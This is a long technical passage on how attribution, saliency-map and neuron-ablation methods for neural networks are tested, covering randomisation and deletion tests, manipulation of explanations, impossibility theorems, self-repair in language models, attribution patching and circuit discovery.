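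They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should score close to zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group of neurons is at least ten times as large as any in a second group of the same size, their theorem gives the second group at most about a 3% chance of matching the first group's contribution to a neuron with random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each block of layers, so randomising one layer can leave the logits largely unchanged. When that happens, a map that changed completely would be misleading.

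These arguments are much weaker when the lowest layers are also random, and guided backpropagation's maps persisted even then. But Binder and colleagues are right to advise using the test to reject methods and not to rank the ones that pass. In their own occlusion test, which blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test.

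Recent repeats of the randomisation test confirm that the result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the overlap between its top 10% of patches and the original top 10% was only 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2, 1.1) and (1.2, 1.0, 1.1) rank their three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. In *Playing the network backward*, the order of pixels changed in maps from LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of approximating Shapley values), but a measure of edge directions stayed at about 0.86 because both methods score patches whose borders come from the image.

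One remedy is to measure how much of the map comes from the image. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of a weather model, randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the trained and random models' maps with each other and with the input. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to average the results over noisy copies of each input. A randomisation test is still worth running if it covers the whole network, uses several seeds, keeps the signs and compares pixel rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for attribution studies, treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

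### Deleting the parts that score highest

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's output after each step. A fast drop suggests that the output depends on the highest-scoring pixels. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first.

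A photograph full of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall just because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

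Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), includes this retraining in the test. It scores every pixel of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring share with the average colour, and trains new networks on the result. The better the scores, the less accurate the new networks should be. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and of dishes (Food 101).

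| How the removed pixels were chosen | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| At random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

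Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest barely reduced the new networks' accuracy. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than choosing pixels at random, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

The two successful methods differ from SmoothGrad in how they combine the gradients of the noisy copies. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad averages them to 0. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance, and both get 9. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

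That may largely explain why they won. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object, such as a bird, from the background. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a test that gives blurred maps better scores must be partly measuring something other than how well they reflect the network.

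ROAR also judges the scores by training a different network from the one they explain. Suppose an alarm uses only detector 1, and a map correctly attributes its decisions to that detector alone. If someone removes detector 1 and retrains, the new network will learn to use detector 2 and its accuracy won't change, so the correct map will look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest removing pixels in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once every redundant copy is gone. They also tested an artificial dataset with 4 useful inputs out of 16, using a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the useful ones remained. ROAR can therefore help show which inputs in a dataset carry useful information, but it can't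 validate the map for a single decision.

Later methods fine-tune the existing network to handle missing inputs instead of training a new one. *F-Fidelity* (2024) does this before running the deletion test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does it for the language model RoBERTa by hiding tokens during fine-tuning, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. This works well if people then use the fine-tuned model, because the test and the explanation concern the same network. If the fine-tuned copy is used only for the test, the tested network still differs from the one being explained, though less than in ROAR.

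Changing the fill colour for deleted pixels can also change how attribution methods rank, as it did for six methods in an experiment cited by *Back to the Baseline* (2025). For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* argues that a deletion test can penalise a method just because its scores lead to more or less information being removed at each step, and corrects for the expected loss. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the problem that a masked image may give the right output through different internal features. Its tests check whether the output still depends on the features behind the original prediction, and whether evidence for the class appears even when the input is a black image.

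A deletion curve is still useful evidence about one decision if the result holds for more than one way of filling in the deleted pixels and the map beats both random scores and an edge detector. Without those controls, the curve may mostly measure how badly the network performs on images with parts missing.

### Changes that should leave the map alone

The opposite kind of test changes something irrelevant and checks that the map stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it:

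w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every image, so their explanations should presumably be the same. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones.

Gradient × input can give a different score when only the scale of the input changes. If f(x) = 2x and x = 1, the score is 2. Recording the same input on a scale that is lower by 1 changes x to 0 and the function to 2x + 2, so the score becomes 0 even though the output is still 2. Integrated gradients can change too, because a baseline of zero represents a different input on the new scale. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted pictures of digits from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, a baseline of zero changed from black to white. Defining the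 baseline as the darkest value in the data fixed that case, but the method failed again when they added a chequerboard pattern instead of a constant brightness, and the chequerboard appeared in the map.

Integrated gradients avoids this second failure if the baseline moves with the data. When black also becomes a chequerboard, x − x′ and the gradients along the path don't change, so the method returns the original scores. A user should therefore define the baseline by what it means, such as "no light", and convert it whenever the data are rescaled. Gradient × input can't be corrected this way because its baseline is always the number zero.

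Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, instead changed the photograph, raising or lowering every pixel at random by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The change was hard to see and didn't alter the predicted class. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the result is mainly a reason not to read meaning into individual pixels.

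Deliberate changes of the same size altered the heat map far more. An algorithm searched in 300 small steps for the change that would move the map furthest without changing the predicted class. For a photograph of a lorry, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the lorry. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack but still vulnerable.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Their algorithm adjusts the image to minimise

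‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x_adv is the altered one, h is the map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They could give a picture of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six attribution methods and four network designs. In the main experiment, with 100 images per method, the predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

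The cause is the sharp bend in ReLU. As a neuron's sum goes from −0.1 to 0.1, its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a deep network has a great many such bends near any image. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU, for the explanation only, with the smooth function

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

As the input rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 goes only from 0.475 to 0.525. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, for the normalised gradient of a softplus network, the possible change in the map is at most proportional to β. It also reports that β values around 1 recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one. Both methods make the map steadier by describing the network's average behaviour around the image,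 which may differ from its behaviour at the image itself.

It is debatable whether fragility is the method's fault. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the gradient gives the correct slope at both images, and that the network's behaviour changes abruptly between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) adds that the usual tests are based on the assumption that images that look similar to people are also similar to the model. A small test with random noise is still worth doing, because anyone who acts on a map needs to know which parts of it would stay the same if the photograph were slightly different.

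Someone auditing another organisation's model faces a more serious problem, because the developer could alter the model rather than the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model can be trained to produce almost any explanation while behaving normally on real data. For example, if two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, the functions x1 and 10x2 − 9x1 give identical outputs on every real example, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−9, 10). Real photographs also occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the data leave the model's gradient undetermined in many directions. A heat map from an untrusted developer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a forbidden input.

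### What the scores cannot settle

Even with no attacker and a well-chosen baseline, users can't answer some questions with integrated gradients or SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who has an attribution score for one feature and wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in that feature, such as whether a slightly higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

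The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition.
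- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple bends further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose the only feature has value 1 and its baseline is 0. By completeness, its score must be f(1) − f(0). The table compares three functions.

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
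| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| max(−x, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises |

The first two have the same score and respond in opposite ways. The third has a score of zero but is just as sensitive as the others. The proof does the same thing in general: it fixes whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, then bends the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. The result is

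specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly finding it absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit, so a user who relies on the score alone has no guarantee of doing better. The theorem applies both to finding which way to change a feature and to finding whether the model is sensitive to it at all. As an example of the second, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated outcome.

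Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since training might never produce such awkward functions. They used five datasets of tables and three of images, trained ten networks on each, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better or worse than random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image test covered only one pixel at a time, which is narrower than what most people want to learn from a heat map. The networks were also small, so the experiment supports the view that the theorem matters in practice but doesn't show how often large models behave this way.

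The theorem leaves several questions answerable:

- For a small enough change, the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature.
- For a linear model, all the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- Integrated gradients and SHAP still divide the difference between the output and its baseline, which is what they were designed to do.
- For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again.

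The last option has a guarantee if we know a limit on how steeply the output can change. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a watermark covers ten pixels, and about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing the pixel values by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. That takes a lot of computation for a large model, but most users want to test a more specific change and need far fewer runs.

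### When two methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients frequently gave conflicting explanations on four real-world datasets. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from satellite radar images, points out that a single method can also give conflicting results when the baseline or the size of the occluding patch changes.

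Disagreement between two heat maps doesn't prove that one is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how each method represents missing features and how it divides up effects that depend on several features together. The first is easy to check by giving both methods the same baseline. If the maps then agree, the originals differed because they measured contributions against different baselines. If they still differ, a joint effect is a likely reason, as it was when integrated gradients and Shapley values gave different attributions for min(x1, x2). The gradient belongs in a separate comparison because it measures the effect of a small change in a feature rather than the feature's contribution.

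Correlated features also cause disagreement between models. Suppose the alarm's two detectors always agree, and retraining gives one network that uses only the first detector and another, equally accurate, that uses only the second. A ranking that must put one detector above the other can't stay the same for both networks and describe each correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring the group as a whole avoids the problem. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, which is a good reason to trust a region's score more than a pixel's.

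### Checks with a known answer

The most direct way to test a method is to build a task where the right map is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that a network can name the shape only by looking at it. Some of the shapes are very small, which exposes methods that produce large blobs. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs work similarly. These tests can catch a method that highlights the wrong object. However, the low correlation between rankings in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison suggests that a method that passes on a small network with simple shapes may still fail on a network of a different design. A better test uses the network under examination, for instance by fine-tuning a copy to rely on a watermark and then checking whether the method highlights the watermark.

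The best way to check a heat map for a single decision is to change the region it highlights and see whether the model's output changes. If the map highlights a watermark, the user can replace it with several realistic backgrounds, run the model on each, and then do the same with a low-scoring region of equal size. This directly tests whether the highlighted region affects the decision, without relying on the axioms. The test can still miss redundant evidence, so it helps to remove highlighted regions together as well as one at a time.

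The same approach works inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, and then steered each feature to measure its effect. For a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 (not statistically significant) with its direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Attribution scores were therefore somewhat useful for choosing which features to test first, but steering was still needed to find out what each one did.

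## Finding the neurons that mattered to a decision

A heat map shows which tokens or pixels affected an output, but not how the network used them. Learning how requires finding the neurons between the input and output that affected the decision. Changing a neuron's activation tests its effect directly, but the result depends on the replacement value and on how later layers respond.

### Choosing a replacement value

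Zero ablation sets an activation to 0. In the alarm network at (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 1. Zeroing h1 gives y = 0 − 1 = −1, so the output falls by 2. Zeroing h2 gives y = 2 − 0 = 2, so the output rises by 1, which confirms that h2 lowers the output.

Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation instead. Over the four on/off inputs, h1 averages (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 and h2 averages 0.25. Patching copies the activation from a different input, such as (1, 0), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.

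| Replacement | h1 | Change in y | h2 | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 → 0 | −2 | 1 → 0 | +1 |
| Mean over the four inputs | 2 → 1 | −1 | 1 → 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Value at (1, 0) | 2 → 1 | −1 | 1 → 0 | +1 |

All six numbers are correct, but the methods make different comparisons. Zero ablation compares the neuron with a silent one, and mean ablation compares it with its usual state. Patching is the most useful for explaining why two inputs produced different outputs, or the same one. Patching both neurons from (1, 0) leaves y at 1, because the alarm also sounds for that input, and the two effects of −1 and +1 cancel.

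The neuron with the largest activation need not have the largest effect on the output. At (1, 1), h1 is twice as active as h2, but patching either one with its value from (1, 0) moves the output equally far.

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces. No reading of the detectors gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, and the intact alarm never outputs −1. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that setting channels to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is possibly because ReLU neurons often output zero anyway, whereas a constant average may be an unusual state for them.

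For a gated neuron, which can be positive or negative, zero has no special status. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on the false version of the same statement. The neutral value is the midpoint, 1. Zeroing the neuron therefore goes past neutral and pushes it a third of the way from there to its value on the false statement. If the neuron's average over the dataset were 2.5, mean ablation would remove only half of the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

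λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on this one. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 substitutes the value from the opposite statement. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −0.33 and mean ablation a dose of 0.5. "Ablating" a neuron may therefore remove quite different amounts of signal in different studies.

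### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron that responds to only one class looks like an obvious candidate for explaining that class. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then ablated each unit and recorded how much the network's performance suffered.

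In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less, though most of the negative correlation came from early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than others. The paper warned that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading. It also noted that it had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or textures.

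Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when it was ablated, but a good predictor of the fall in the worst-affected class. Ablating the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units made almost no difference.

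Both results can be true, and the second is more relevant for explaining a single decision. The output to measure is the logit of the class in question, or the difference between that logit and another class's, because an average over all classes will hide most of one unit's effect.

Redundancy can make the results of single-neuron ablation misleading, as it does with occlusion. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues in which ablating single units reproduced the original result, but ablating several together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

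Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. They cut average selectivity in a CIFAR-10 network by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Increasing selectivity made networks perform worse. Networks can therefore do without class-selective units, but a network trained without this term may still rely on the ones it has. That reliance may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating these units does more damage in the early epochs than later.

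### When other components compensate

A small change to the alarm shows why an ablation can understate what a neuron was doing. Let h2 take its input from h1 instead of from the detectors:

h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1)

Because h1 always equals x1 + x2, every activation and output stays the same. But zeroing h1 at (1, 1) now switches off h2 as well, so y falls to 0 instead of −1. The direct effect of h1, meaning what it adds directly to the output, is still 2, but its total effect, which includes its effect through h2, is only 1.

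McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual statements to complete and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the correct answer, partly making up for the loss. Some later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and would have been a natural explanation for this resilience.

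Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text, ablating individual attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer). Their definition is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the rewired alarm it is −1 − (−2) = 1.

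Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the cause, possibly 30%, was not another component at all but the normalisation step before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Ablation usually makes the stream smaller, which changes S to a smaller S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

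Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head was adding 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in scale raises the logit by 0.30 and removing the head lowers it by 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. In one head that the researchers examined closely, S/S′ was above 1 on all the tokens they selected when they used zero ablation, and on about 91% when they used activations from unrelated text. Zero ablation is therefore risky in language models.

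Ablation can understate the importance of a whole group of components when other components compensate for its loss. A standard test prompt for GPT-2 small, an early language model, reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads help to write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit gap between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

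No score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They instead remove the main components first and then measure how much importance each remaining one gains, because a backup becomes essential once the component it backs up is gone. When they ranked GPT-2's heads this way, a known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution score taken from the intact model. The user still has to know which components to remove first.

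Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair was there all along. In the rewired alarm, h2 doesn't begin to help when h1 disappears. It was subtracting 1 from the output and merely stops. To test this idea, they asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the right and wrong answers. The researchers changed these neurons' activations by controlled doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the answer:

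E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the later unit contributes when the dose is 0, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the main neurons. The contribution of a unit that switched on only when the main neurons were severely disrupted would stay flat and then jump, whereas that of a unit that counteracted them from the start would follow a line with a negative slope. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well.

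This is good evidence that standing opposition explains many cases of apparent repair, but weaker evidence for the paper's proposal that it explains all of them. The later units came from a list selected for output vectors that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the task was a single kind of true/false question. Rushing and Nanda, who studied ordinary text, thought a single mechanism unlikely.

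Reporting a neuron's direct and total effects together helps explain an individual decision. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, something downstream is offsetting the direct effect, and the next step is to ablate the neuron together with the components whose contributions changed.

### What a neuron can do and what it did

Steering a neuron to a high value shows how it can affect the output, but that effect can be large even if the neuron contributed nothing to the decision on the input in question. At (0, 0), forcing h2 up to 1 would push the alarm's output to −1, but h2 was at zero and had no part in keeping the alarm silent.

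Strong steering can even give the wrong direction for a neuron's effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, examined a neuron while the model was completing a sentence with "Austin", the capital of Texas. A moderate increase in the neuron's activation slightly raised the lead of "Austin" over "the", by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Large increases and decreases both reduced the lead sharply, so a test that used only a large increase would have suggested that the neuron works against "Austin".

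To explain a past decision, the replacement value should be an activation the neuron has on comparable inputs. In the same study, the researcher compared a prompt that leads to "Austin" with one that leads to "Sacramento", the capital of California. Replacing a single neuron's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost zero to 15.4%. This shows that the difference in that neuron's activation between the two prompts could make "Sacramento" much more likely, but it doesn't rule out other neurons having the same effect.

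### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every neuron separately is too slow, so researchers usually estimate all the effects at once from gradients, then patch only the neurons with the highest scores.

The simplest estimate multiplies a neuron's activation h by the gradient of the chosen output F:

score(h) = h × ∂F/∂h

In the original alarm at (1, 1), this gives h1 a score of 2 × 1 = 2 and h2 a score of 1 × (−1) = −1. Each score is exactly the change caused by zero ablation with the sign reversed, because the output is a weighted sum of the two activations and removing a neuron subtracts its contribution.

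Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced as a fast substitute for patching, replaces the activation with the difference between two inputs:

AtP(n) = (n(x_patch) − n(x)) × ∂F/∂n

Here x is the original input, at which the gradient is computed, and x_patch is the input that supplies the replacement. Scoring all the neurons takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many there are. With x_patch = (1, 0), h1 scores (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 and h2 scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = +1, which again match the real effects.

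The estimate fails when later layers respond nonlinearly. Saturation recurs inside the rewired alarm network, where a small increase in h1 adds to y directly and subtracts the same amount through h2, so the gradient of y with respect to h1 is 0.

Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, gets round this by extending integrated gradients to hidden neurons:

conductance(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

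As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, and the formula adds up the neuron's influence weighted by how fast its activation is changing. In practice, a computer approximates this in small steps, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step. The table compares the scores of h1 with its real contribution, using (0, 0) as the baseline.

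| Measure for h1 at (1, 1) | Original alarm | Rewired alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real contribution, from zeroing h1 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Conductance | 2 | 1 |

The score of h2 is −1 in every case. Conductance can also be divided among the inputs. In the original alarm, each detector contributes +1 through h1 and −0.5 through h2, for a total of 0.5, which equals its integrated gradients score.

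Arora and colleagues point out that recent benchmarks have mostly used other adaptations of integrated gradients. One of these, IG-activations, moves the neuron's own activation from its baseline to its actual value instead of moving the input. It also gives h1 the correct score of 1 in the rewired alarm. Like conductance, it needs several backward passes.

Even rough attribution scores can help researchers choose which neurons to test. In the Gemma study, changing the 100 neurons with the highest scores on one pair of prompts raised the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The predicted effects were accurate when the researcher changed a few neurons but too high when many were changed together, because normalisation and interactions between neurons weakened the combined effect.

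### Replacing the gradients with relevance

Relevance patching, or RelP, aims for a better estimate without the extra passes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

RelP(n) = (n(x_patch) − n(x)) × ρ(n)

The forward pass doesn't change. On the way back, however, the method treats certain parts of each nonlinear operation as constants.

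The SiLU function is SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At z = −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum of about −0.28 and its slope is zero, so the gradient makes z look unimportant. RelP holds σ(z) at its current value of 0.218, so the estimate for z becomes −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, which equals the change in SiLU's output from z = 0.

Normalisation causes a related problem. Doubling the residual stream leaves the normalised stream essentially unchanged, so the gradient × input scores for the residual stream's coordinates add up to zero. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, which preserves the total. It also treats attention weights as constants, as early adaptations of LRP to transformers did.

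Gradient × input double-counts the output of gated neurons because they multiply two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each factor gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP corrects this by halving both scores so that they add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the names swapped in the second sentence. They measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the real effects of patching. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was also clearly better for the residual stream, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. These scores are for whole blocks rather than single neurons.

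RelP doesn't help with every nonlinearity. An active ReLU neuron already has a constant slope, so the basic version of RelP gives h1 a score of 0 in the rewired alarm, just as the gradient does. RelP's advantage also depends on what is being scored. Arora and colleagues found that RelP and a form of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08 for Llama 3.1 on a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

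### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A good ranking of neurons makes it possible to estimate how many of them a model needs for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B using sentence openings that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of openings, with a singular subject in one and a plural subject in the other. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two different tokens as two units.

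Their two tests both start from the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Let m(M) be the gap in the full model, m(∅) the gap when every unit under study is at its mean, m(C) the gap when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and m(not C) the gap when everything except the circuit does. Then, averaging each gap over the test sentences,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

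completeness = [m(not C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model has a gap of 5 and the fully ablated model has a gap of 1. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit reduces the gap to 1.2, its completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness. This completeness score is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attribution scores.

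Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out a neuron that lowers the output, so a high score can mean that the circuit's output is too high. If the circuit for the original alarm at (1, 1) contains only h1, then m(C) is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, m(∅) is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and m(M) is 1. Faithfulness is then (1.75 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

Neuron activations had a hundredfold advantage over MLP output coordinates when integrated gradients were used to choose the units. With that method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but switching to RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons, out of at least 2.3 million neuron activations in a five-word opening, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

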